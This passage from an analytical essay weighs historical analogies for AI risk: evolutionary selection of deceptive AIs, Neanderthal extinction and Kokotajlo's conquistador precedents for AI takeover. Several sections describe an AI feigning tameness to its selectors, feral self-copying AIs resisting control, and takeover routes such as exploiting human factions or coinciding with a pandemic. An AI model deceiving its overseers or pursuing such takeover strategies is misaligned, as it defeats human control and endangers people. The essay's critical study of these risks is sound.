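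They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor because it has more uses and engineers understand it less well. But they point out that breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without understanding genes, despite occasional accidents such as poisonous potatoes. This is a fair answer to the claim that people can't guide selection without understanding what they are selecting. The example of aviation is less reassuring, because plane crashes are widely reported and the airline loses money. If an AI agent made money for its owner by quietly deceiving other people, the owner might profit for years before anyone noticed.

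A sufficiently intelligent AI might also deceive the people who select it by finding out what they want and pretending to be tame, which a dog can't do. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain how selection made it selfish in the first place. This objection works against Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it is less reassuring about AI risk in general, because training could produce an unwanted goal in some other way, as it did with the agent that sought red things instead of doors. Developers would then be choosing the systems that looked tame, whether or not they were. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe, but they set aside cases in which selfishness doesn't build up over many generations, because those aren't Darwinian.

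They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral". If AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could favour those best at resisting control. They still disagree about how close we are to this. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. They think AI capable of evolving may emerge soon from current trends. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want people to keep absolute and centralized control over AI reproduction. They are especially worried about speed, because an AI could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself without waiting for chance mutations.

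Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close this danger is. They respond in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This principle is a reason to take precautions now, but not evidence that the danger is close.

### What each side expects to see

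Pinker, Zador and LeCun would expect AI systems to go on doing what people ask as they become more capable, with no interest in power unless someone gives them one. Carlsmith's argument suggests that some systems with badly chosen goals would resist correction once they could plan well enough to see why it mattered. Hendrycks and his critics make predictions about whole populations of AI systems:

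| | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that deceive people | They spread, because they get better results | Developers find them and remove them |
| Safety under competition | Companies relax their rules and check less | Safety can improve, as it did in aviation |
| Where selfishness appears | In ordinary commercial use | Mainly where AIs reproduce without human control |

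A single deceptive AI would not settle the matter. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that deceptive systems have already appeared without anyone intending it, and a breeder can also produce a bad dog by accident. The successors of such systems would be better evidence. If developers correct the problem and later systems deceive people less, AI development looks like domestication. If deception becomes more common with each generation because deceptive systems are more profitable, Hendrycks's account looks more plausible. A decline in detected deception would be harder to interpret, because later systems might be better at hiding it.

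Laboratory experiments can help only if they reproduce the right kind of selection. Researchers in evolutionary robotics, for example, breed robot designs over many simulated generations, but *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* points out that these methods model artificial rather than natural selection. They can show what happens when a researcher chooses which designs reproduce, the situation that worries Hendrycks's critics least.

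In real deployments, someone would have to notice when a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between the two until they can measure it. They propose that existing safety assessments also test whether an AI deployment has become able to evolve.

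## Did modern humans displace the Neanderthals by being more capable?

Unlike gorillas, Neanderthals made stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) arrived from Africa. Hendrycks and colleagues write that humans "helped drive" them to extinction, shortly after calling intelligence "a key factor" in human dominance. "Helped drive" is cautious enough to fit most of the explanations researchers have proposed. But the example supports a warning about more capable machines only if Neanderthals disappeared because modern humans were more capable, and scientists who study ancient humans disagree about that.

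### Competition for food

The explanation closest to the AI analogy is that modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals for the same resources. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two groups exploited similar niches.

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, Timmermann (2020) simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moving through ice-age landscapes as the climate changed, eating the same food and occasionally interbreeding. He ran the model with and without abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition, and compared the results with fossils, genetic data and archaeology. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but the simulated extinction was realistic only when he made *Homo sapiens* considerably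 better at exploiting scarce food.

The model doesn't specify what gave modern humans their advantage. Timmermann's institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, suggests better hunting, stronger resistance to disease or higher fertility, and only better hunting has much to do with intelligence. The result also shows only that this model doesn't match the evidence unless modern humans have an advantage, and other models match it without one.

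In a newer simulation, modern humans contribute to the Neanderthals' extinction without having to be superior. Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues at the University of Cantabria modelled Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, using climate and animal data to estimate how many people each area could feed. According to Discover's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*, climate change alone killed off all the Neanderthals in less than 2% of simulations. Extinction became much more likely when modern humans multiplied and spread. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) reports that this effect required neither better technology nor fighting. Neanderthal bands lasted longer when they stayed in contact with other bands. After a cold period emptied an area, Neanderthals from elsewhere could normally resettle it, until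 modern humans got in the way.

Climate history also suggests that modern humans played some part in the Neanderthals' disappearance. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that suitable habitat had shrunk to a similar size before, about 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals survived both times.

### Were Neanderthals less able?

Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, compared the archaeological records of Neanderthals and of modern humans who lived at the same time. They assessed eleven hypotheses, most of which credit modern humans with an advantage such as language, better weapons, a wider diet or larger social networks. They found that none had adequate archaeological support. For example, some researchers had argued that fixing stone tools to handles required a modern mind, because modern humans in South Africa made a complicated glue from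 plant gum, beeswax and ochre about 70,000 years ago. But Neanderthals were making pitch by about 200,000 years ago, by heating birch bark to 340–400°C without oxygen.

Archaeologists can compare only abilities that leave traces, and a small difference in ability may have been enough for modern humans to displace the Neanderthals. *Living on the edge*, a study of Neanderthal population dynamics, calculates that a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children would have led to extinction within 2,000 years. So although Villa and Roebroeks make a large gap in ability less plausible, they can't rule out that a small one was decisive.

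The long history of contact also counts against the idea that modern humans were simply superior. *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens* describes fossils from a Greek cave which suggest that modern humans reached Europe more than 200,000 years ago. They also lived in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, between 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. Yet for more than 20,000 years after that, all the human fossils known from the region are Neanderthal. If modern humans had a decisive advantage, they acquired it late. It could reasonably be attributed to culture, which took a long time to build up, but then the advantage came from accumulated knowledge rather than more intelligent individuals.

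### Small populations

There were never many Neanderthals. They lived in small, isolated groups, and estimates of their total number range from about 5,000 to 70,000. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether such a population could have died out without any competition from modern humans. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, with ten runs for each setting, using software that conservation biologists use to study endangered animals. To avoid assuming that Neanderthals were inferior, they based the birth and death rates on those of modern hunter-gatherers.

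Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations of 50. The greater danger was an Allee effect, in which a sparse population reproduces more slowly because its members have trouble finding mates. In the model, the average gap between a woman's births works out at

3 × (1 + A/N) years,

where N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. When A was about 300, a population of 1,000 had a gap of about four years instead of three, and died out in all ten runs. The gap grows as the population shrinks, to nearly five years at 500 people and twelve years at 100. A four-year gap is common among modern hunter-gatherers, so the effect doesn't need to be extreme. But nobody has measured A for Neanderthals.

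The Scientist's *Homo sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise* quotes Vaesen as saying that the extinction may have been "just bad luck". The timing makes it hard to believe that luck was the whole explanation. If the Neanderthals had been equally likely to die out at any time in 300,000 years, the chance of their dying out in a particular 10,000-year period would be only 1 in 30. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have sped up the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. Modern humans could have done this without being more capable than the Neanderthals.

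### Migration and chance

If two equally skilled gamblers play for long enough, and one of them gets new money whenever he goes broke, the other will lose everything. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) argue in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* that something similar could have happened to the Neanderthals.

The model starts with a Europe full of Neanderthal bands. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes its place, regardless of species. Occasionally, the replacement is instead a band of modern humans from Africa. Modern humans can therefore return to Europe after dying out there, but Neanderthals can't. Modern humans always take over eventually, however rare the migrants are.

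Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each setting to see how long replacement would take. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, the model is consistent with 12,000 years of coexistence if each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years. They also let Neanderthals migrate to Africa, and modern humans still replaced them about 90% of the time when Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe and equal numbers migrated each way.

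This shows only that chance could have produced the outcome. Kolodny and Feldman take no position on whether modern humans had a cognitive advantage. Their model also assumes that modern humans kept migrating to Europe, and greater ability might be part of the reason they did. But they warn against treating the art and complex tools that spread through Europe around this time as proof of greater ability, because these may have resulted from the expansion rather than caused it.

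### Interbreeding, and the word "displaced"

Villa and Roebroeks think modern humans may have largely absorbed the Neanderthals. People outside Africa get roughly 1.5% to 2.1% of their DNA from Neanderthals. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* reports that a Princeton University team led by the geneticist Joshua Akey identified at least three periods of interbreeding, about 200,000 to 250,000, 100,000 to 120,000 and 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. The team also lowered its estimate of the effective number of breeding Neanderthals from 3,400 to 2,400. Akey compares modern humans to waves slowly eroding a beach.

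*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* models small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities. The newcomers come from a population so much larger than the Neanderthals' that the model treats it as infinite. As an invented example, if newcomers supplied 1% of the genes in each generation, the Neanderthal share after *n* generations would be 0.99ⁿ. It would fall below a tenth after 230 generations, or a little under 6,000 years.

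There is also evidence against absorption. *Strong reproductive isolation between humans and Neanderthals* (Currat and Excoffier, 2011) simulated modern humans spreading out of Africa and found that today's small share of Neanderthal DNA is compatible with an interbreeding rate below 2%. But Villa and Roebroeks suggest the share was originally larger and fell because some Neanderthal genes made male hybrids infertile. Timmermann's model has not settled the question either. His institute says interbreeding did not cause the extinction, but *Simulating Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) lists low levels of interbreeding among the main causes, along with competition.

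"Displaced" is partly misleading, because Neanderthals are among the ancestors of billions of living people, and some of their DNA survives. Villa and Roebroeks write that in this sense Neanderthals did not go extinct. But their communities and distinctive anatomy did disappear. Villa and Roebroeks compare this to the arrival of farmers in Europe about 7,500 years ago, who gradually displaced the local hunter-gatherers. The hunter-gatherers' maternal lineages still make up 16% of those in Central Europe. Researchers don't attribute that change to farmers being more intelligent.

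### What specialists believe

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 respondents, most of them researchers in the field, to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly different factors had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

| Suggested cause | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Small population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 |
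| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Technological advantages of modern humans | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages of modern humans | 2.19 |

Respondents disagreed more about competition with modern humans than about population factors, so the low rating for cognitive advantages averages very different opinions. Only 29.2% of the researchers invited by email took part, and they may not be typical. Respondents could also rate several causes highly. A small population may explain why the Neanderthals were vulnerable without explaining what finally killed them off. The advantages specialists take most seriously are social, which again suggests that organized groups mattered more than individual intelligence.

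### What each explanation would mean for AI

If modern humans displaced the Neanderthals because they were better at getting food, people should worry about AI systems that compete with them for land, energy or money. Such systems could outcompete people without being hostile. But their advantage might not be intelligence, since an AI that could easily copy itself would have an advantage more like high fertility.

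If the Neanderthals died out because there were so few of them, the analogy is reassuring. There are now more than eight billion people, and most are in much closer contact with one another than Neanderthal bands were.

Kolodny and Feldman's model suggests a different danger, that AI could eventually hold every job and public office without being better at any of them, if AI systems kept taking over positions and people never got them back. However, employers don't choose replacements at random, and people can stop introducing new AI systems, whereas Neanderthals couldn't control how many modern humans came from Africa.

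The absorption of Neanderthals through interbreeding has no clear equivalent with AI, because people and AI systems can't have children together. Absorption was a gentler end than extermination, but few people would be happy if humanity left only a small trace in its successors, like the roughly 2% of Neanderthal DNA that many people carry today.

If numbers, isolation or chance decided the outcome, the case is weak evidence about the role of intelligence. It still shows that a human population can vanish without anyone planning to remove it. In the simulation, modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction just by living where Neanderthals might have resettled. So the case supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that harm can be unintentional better than it supports their claim about intelligence.

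Other human species also disappeared, including *Homo erectus* and the Denisovans, a group related to the Neanderthals. Timmermann describes the causes of these earlier extinctions as unresolved, and Kolodny and Feldman leave the Denisovans out of their study because there is so little data. Like the Neanderthals, the Denisovans left DNA in living people. These points weaken the argument that modern humans were probably more capable because they are the only survivors.

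### When the source fact is uncertain

In the numerical example about human desires, the fact about the source was certain. Here we're certain that the Neanderthals disappeared, but not why. Let C be the claim that modern humans' greater ability was the main cause, and let X be the claim that more capable populations generally displace less capable ones.

Suppose someone thinks X is as likely as not. They give C a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, so before looking at any archaeology, they give C a probability of 0.4. Finding out that C was true would raise their probability for X to 0.75, and finding out that it was false would lower it to 0.33. If the archaeology leaves them with a probability *q* for C, and tells them nothing else about X, then

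P(X) = (*q* × 0.75) + ((1 − *q*) × 0.33).

| Probability of C after the archaeology (*q*) | Probability of X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 |

A writer who cites the Neanderthals as a clear case of displacement by a more capable species is using the top row. Someone whose confidence in C didn't change after reading the research should not change their view of X. If they now find C less likely, the case should make them slightly less confident that more capable populations generally win.

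New discoveries could change *q*. Kolodny and Feldman explain that if modern humans replaced the Neanderthals by chance, they might have become common in Europe and then declined sharply before finally taking over. Such a decline would have been very unlikely if modern humans had a strong advantage, so evidence of one would count against C. That evidence would be hard to find, because archaeologists have few remains from the period and may have mistaken some early modern human sites for Neanderthal ones.

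## Do the European conquests show that a small, better-equipped group can take over?

Historians know much more about the fall of the Aztec and Inca empires than about the end of the Neanderthals, because many of the people involved left accounts. The conquests also resemble the kind of AI takeover people fear more closely than the other precedents do. The conquerors started with very little power and set out to gain it over organized states.

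### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020) begins *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* by saying that he is not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail, and was still unsure how the conquistadors won so much so quickly. He calls them successful because they achieved their goals, not because he approves of what they did.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave that June, Kokotajlo said that people who think an AI would need godlike technology to take over imagine it starting in a laboratory with little money and few other resources. They assume it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

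Cortés had a small force with 13 horses, while the Aztec empire had several million people. In Kokotajlo's account, the emperor Moctezuma received Cortés in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and Cortés took him hostage. Because Cortés's expedition was illegal, a Spanish governor then sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses, but he returned the next year with a much larger army and took the city.

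Pizarro arrived in Peru during an epidemic, just after the Inca emperor Atahualpa had beaten his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised to come in peace, ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and received more help from home than the two Spaniards. He wanted ports from which Portugal could control trade, not whole empires.

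| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | about 500, later 1,000 | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | tens of thousands of warriors or more | some of the Inca generals | local rivals of his enemies |
| Epidemic | smallpox, after he fled the capital | before he arrived | none that mattered |
| Result | Aztec capital fell in 1521 | Spanish control complete by 1572 | strategic ports by 1513 |

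Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it, and left, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that they would have lacked the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

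He applies each of his four lessons to AI. An AI with few resources could advise some humans in a conflict with others, and end up ruling both sides. It might need only a moderate edge, such as better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. If it knew little about the world when it escaped from training, it could learn along the way, as Cortés did. Several AIs might take over while competing with one another, just as the conquistadors won while fighting among themselves.

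### Who defeated the Aztecs?

The figure of 500 men counts only the Spaniards. One of the myths in the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* is that they toppled the empire by themselves. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the invasion would have been impossible without Indigenous allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, refuge and knowledge of the land.

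Estimates of the allies' numbers vary widely. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes one commander leading ten thousand Tlaxcaltecs into Tenochtitlan in 1521. Kokotajlo gives a range of 80,000 to 200,000 for all the allies at the final assault, alongside about 1,000 Spaniards, which would make roughly 99% of the attackers Indigenous. He gives the Aztecs 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so although a small force started the war, the two armies at the end may have been about the same size.

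The Spaniards were also at the Tlaxcaltecs' mercy more than once. The Tlaxcaltecs attacked when they first met, and according to HistoryNet, an even larger force returned the next day and kept the Spaniards on the defensive. The following year, after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan, Tlaxcaltec chiefs came to assure the survivors that they were still allies. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* says they helped treat the Spaniards' wounds and took them to Tlaxcala, where they planned to retake Tenochtitlan. If the chiefs had destroyed the expedition instead, Cortés would probably be a minor figure in history.

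This makes it harder to credit Cortés's cunning. Tlaxcala's leaders disagreed about the alliance and chose it for their own reasons. Much of the diplomacy also depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who interpreted for the Spaniards and was skilled at turning enemies into allies. Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain". In HistoryNet's summary of his view, Cortés was extremely lucky and survived a civil war among Indigenous peoples rather than engineering a military victory. Cortés and his companions then wrote accounts that made him the hero.

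In his essay, Kokotajlo says the allies were crucial, and counts winning them over as part of the conquistadors' skill. The disagreement is about whether Cortés was using the Tlaxcaltecs or they were using him. If he persuaded them to fight his war, his success is some evidence that a clever newcomer can take control of much larger forces, but it is much weaker evidence if they used him in a war they already wanted.

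Experts also disagree about the size of the Spaniards' technological edge. Their handguns took about two minutes to reload, and many of them swapped their metal armour for the quilted cotton local warriors wore. But one reader of the essay quoted a military historian who puts Indigenous weapons thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, because they lacked steel, warhorses and long pikes. If the historian is right, the conquest of Mexico is a poor example of a group winning with only a moderate technological edge.

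Kokotajlo later tested some of his own views by writing down predictions before reading a 1,400-page history from the 1830s. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that horses mattered more than he had expected. He had not thought to list ships, but the Spaniards built a small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and he now thinks it may have been necessary for their victory. He was unsure whether the Aztecs had been worse at diplomacy, because he could not tell how unreasonable their mistakes were at the time.

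### Peru and the Indian Ocean

The evidence that cunning mattered is stronger for Peru. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving, while the Incas, according to the same post, knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro past their defences, met him unarmed, and kept obeying their emperor after Pizarro captured him. But the epidemic had helped start the civil war, so Pizarro could exploit divisions he had not created.

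The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the wider idea that Europeans won because they were better at war. He attacks the military revolution thesis. As Kinkel (2019) explains in a review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, this thesis holds that guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to build larger, better-trained armies and the bureaucracies to run them. According to the New York Journal of Books review, Sharman argues that the conquistadors won in Latin America through local alliances and European diseases. Pizarro's men had only a few cannon and basic muskets, and they fought mostly hand to hand.

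Sharman explains events in the Indian Ocean differently. According to London Review Bookshop's summary of *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. They deferred to the strong states of Asia and Africa, and they controlled the sea largely because local rulers cared about land and were mostly indifferent to war and trade at sea. Sharman writes in the book that expansion involved "European deference and subordination" as much as domination.

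On this view, Afonso could take and hold ports because the great powers of the region did not much want them and tolerated him, not because he could have beaten those powers. This explanation can't be complete, since some of his enemies fought hard for the ports and had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo also thinks that Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better than their rivals'. But Sharman's argument does limit what the case can show, because capturing a port from a city is very different from taking over India, which the Portuguese did not do.

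A more modest parallel with AI is that an AI might gain influence over activities that people consider unimportant, without defeating anyone in battle. Its position would be insecure if people could take those activities back once they began to care about them. European maritime empires were not especially durable either. In a review of *Empires of the Weak*, Gordon notes Sharman's contrast between the Qing, Mughal and Ottoman land empires, which lasted for centuries, and the European ones, whose lifespans are better measured in decades.

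### The disease objection

Readers of the essay objected that disease did more than technology or cunning to destroy the American empires. Many Europeans were immune to smallpox, but people in the Americas had no immunity. If smallpox was the main cause, the conquests show that a terrible epidemic makes a society vulnerable, and they are weak evidence of what a small group with moderate advantages can do.

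Kokotajlo has a partial answer for Mexico, because smallpox arrived after Cortés had allied with the Tlaxcaltecs, entered the capital and fled from it. The disease also killed Cortés's allies, including some of Tlaxcala's leaders. Before reading the history from the 1830s, Kokotajlo was 80% confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. Afterwards he thought the chance was definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%.

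He was judging his own prediction, and he based his judgement on one old book. He relied partly on the claim that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months through Moctezuma, but Restall argues that Moctezuma was never Cortés's puppet. Whoever is right about Moctezuma, the alliance with Tlaxcala came before the smallpox, so disease can't explain how Cortés got his army, though it might explain why that army won.

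Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease had first killed 90% of a population 10,000 times the size of the conquering force, the force would still have conquered 1,000 times its own number, which is almost as impressive. His critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people doesn't keep working on a smaller scale. Its chain of command collapses, its farmers stop producing enough food, and survivors may fight over who should rule. The critic is right that power doesn't fall in proportion to population, but the arithmetic has a more basic problem. It compares the local population with the Europeans alone and leaves out the allies who did most of the fighting.

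Kokotajlo's main reply is that Afonso succeeded without help from disease. This does show that Europeans could win some surprising victories without it, but Afonso captured only ports, while Cortés and Pizarro brought down whole empires in places where an epidemic had struck. We would expect that pattern if disease was decisive. Three cases can't settle the question, particularly as Afonso's enemies also had guns and had been dealing with foreign traders for centuries.

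### Could an AI have an equivalent advantage?

Kokotajlo's other reply is that an AI might have an equivalent of smallpox. He agreed with a suggestion that it could arrange for a pandemic to coincide with its attempt to take over. He also pointed out that chaos is common. Civil wars, rebellions and ordinary wars all create factions that might welcome an outsider's help, so an AI could wait for such a conflict. He added a condition to his essay, that small groups can take over "in times of chaos & disruption", but later withdrew it after reading more history.

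This reply could make the analogy impossible to refute. Whether historians credited the victory to horses, allies or disease, a defender could answer that an AI might have a technology that works like horses, find allies or make a disease. Kokotajlo similarly argues that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would not need one either.

That argument works only if nothing else took the place of cunning. If the conquistadors won through luck or smallpox, their lack of cunning does not show that an AI could win more easily, because the AI would need luck or a disease instead.

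The rule about averages from the discussion of the human jump also applies here. Your present estimate of the chance of an AI takeover must be the average of the estimates you would hold after learning that disease did or did not decide the conquests. So if learning that it did would not lower your estimate, learning that it did not can't raise it. If someone can find an AI equivalent for every possible cause of the conquests, then the cause historians identify can't add support for their view.

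Parts of the reply can still be tested. Researchers can directly investigate whether AI could help to make a pandemic, by studying the biology and what AI systems can do. If it could, that is a serious reason to worry, but the example of Cortés adds almost nothing to it. The claim that chaos lets small groups of outsiders take over can be checked against history. Kokotajlo himself suggested looking at Europe during the Black Death, and predicted that few such takeovers happened there. If he is right, an epidemic alone is not enough for a takeover. The test is imperfect because nearly everyone near Europe was also vulnerable to plague, whereas most of the Spaniards in Mexico were safe from smallpox.

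### How an AI differs from a conquistador

The conquistadors wanted gold, land, status and converts to Christianity, so their success can't show that an AI would seek power. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later post that uses the same analogy, acknowledges that it assumes a failure of alignment. The conquistadors' familiar motives also made them easier to bargain with, whereas people might find it harder to know what an AI would accept in return for keeping a promise.

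The European conquerors also had a state behind them. Kokotajlo says they mostly won without support from home, but he allows that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their meetings with emperors by claiming to represent a great kingdom. Cortés even gained from the force his own side sent to arrest him. Later, Spain could keep sending soldiers and settlers. An AI acting against its developers would have no state to call on, although it might recruit people or pretend to act for a company or government.

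An AI would depend on computers, electricity and network connections that its overseers run, so they could switch it off. Moctezuma had no comparable control over Cortés. But the Spaniards also depended on local people, and after fleeing Tenochtitlan they had to buy food and water with the gold they had carried out. Dependence did not stop them, because some of the people they depended on wanted them to win. Similarly, the power to switch off an AI protects people only if those who hold it are willing to use it.

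Other differences favour the AI. Cortés had to find a new soldier to replace each one who died, and a good commander took years to train. Anyone with a copy of an AI model and enough hardware can run many copies at once, each with the same skills. AI systems can also work through text and code much faster than people. An AI that gained access to more computers might therefore gain strength in days, whereas Cortés needed two years and many allies.

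Unlike the Incas, people today have heard of Cortés, an advantage that matters if Kokotajlo is right that experience was decisive. He later gave the example of Japan in the 1850s, whose rulers learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming and kept their leader well away from its commander. The world also has no single ruler to capture. A critic of Kokotajlo's follow-up post says the Spanish had much less success against the Maya because the Maya were already divided into many small states.

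### What is left if the allies won the war?

If Indigenous allies did most of the fighting, two of the four lessons lose most of their support. The Spaniards knew little about Mexico, but their guides, interpreters and allied commanders knew a great deal. The Spaniards also quarrelled among themselves, but the peoples of the Aztec empire were far more divided, so the case doesn't show that a divided group can defeat a united one. The lesson about a moderate edge is uncertain, because nobody can separate the effect of Spanish weapons from the effect of the allies.

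The conquests still show that a group can start with a tiny share of the resources and end up in charge, but only if it finds larger groups that want its help. This is enough to refute the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than everyone else combined before it could take over, and it doesn't depend on any theory about how AI systems acquire goals. But it applies only to an AI that wants power, or at least acts as if it did, and it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

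It also fits Kokotajlo's account of conquest in his talk better than it fits the simple idea of a small army beating a large one. He described takeover as persuading people to obey. A leader becomes the person everyone expects everyone else to follow, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. He thinks an AI takeover would probably not be mainly military.

A newcomer that wins with the help of allies has taken over only if it then ends up ruling them. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects but left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs expected something similar from the Spaniards, who were beginning to impose much more direct control. A government that used an AI to defeat a rival could make the same mistake if it assumed the AI would remain a tool after the victory.

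Yet the Spaniards took a long time to gain full control, and epidemics and new arrivals from Spain helped them keep it. The Tlaxcaltecs held on to some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a critic argues that the Spanish did not really control most people until much later. Kokotajlo replies that what matters is when resistance stops having a realistic chance, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. That is a reasonable definition of a takeover, but it puts the takeover of Peru later than the ambush in which Pizarro seized the emperor. After Pizarro killed the emperor, the Spaniards' own puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before he lost support.

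## Do the analogies and the theoretical arguments rest on the same premises?

None of the precedents is strong evidence on its own that advanced AI would be dangerous, but weak evidence can add up. If the cases of human desires, gorillas, Neanderthals and conquistadors all suggest the same danger, a reader might take their agreement as further evidence of it. Whether they should depends on what the precedents have in common with one another and with the theoretical arguments.

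### When does agreement count as evidence?

The nineteenth-century polymath William Whewell thought that a hypothesis was most convincing when it explained facts of a different kind from those that had suggested it. He called this consilience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* gives his example of Newton's theory of gravity, which accounted for the way the Sun and planets disturb one another's motions and the Moon's. The theory also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. In a passage reproduced in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*, Whewell claimed that he knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that turned out to be false. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's, so even consilience may guarantee only that a theory is approximately right.

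The AI precedents don't have this kind of agreement, and mainly have in common that people use them to support the same forecast. Gravity explains both the planets' motions and the precession of the Earth's axis, but the precedents seem to have different causes. Humans pursue proxies for fitness, and they dominate gorillas through accumulated knowledge. The Neanderthals may have died out because there were few of them, and Cortés had allies to help him conquer the Aztecs. Astronomers had also observed precession long before Newton explained it, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover.

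Philosophers today discuss a more modest idea called the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence that is all of one kind. This sounds obvious, but Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it. In their model, an instrument has a probability *r* of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it ignores the facts and gives a positive result at random, with probability *a*. Suppose we test the same consequence of a hypothesis twice and get two positive results. Using two separate instruments supports the hypothesis more than using one instrument twice only if

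1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0.

For example, suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, and a reliable instrument gives a positive result exactly when the hypothesis is true. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive results raise the probability to 0.84 if they come from separate instruments and to 0.88 if they come from the same one. An instrument giving random results would seldom produce two positives in a row, so the repetition makes us trust it more. If we already trusted the instruments, positive results from separate ones would raise the probability more.

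Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that an unreliable source may err in a consistent direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy, for example, repeats the same error at every weighing. In his model of such sources, two fully independent sources are always better than two that share all their faults, but the variety-of-evidence thesis can still fail for partly independent sources. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, later found that the thesis can fail even when the sources are probably reliable, and concluded that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

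The AI precedents are more like the bathroom scales than like an instrument that gives random readings. If human history is a poor guide to machines, another example from it will probably mislead us in the same direction. Adding examples won't reveal the problem either, because the facts about humans are the same whether or not they apply to AI. So the exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found are little help to someone whose several precedents all depend on the same doubtful link to AI.

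### Sharing a conclusion and sharing a premise

Two arguments can safely share a conclusion if they start from different premises. But if they share a premise, a mistake in it can undermine both.

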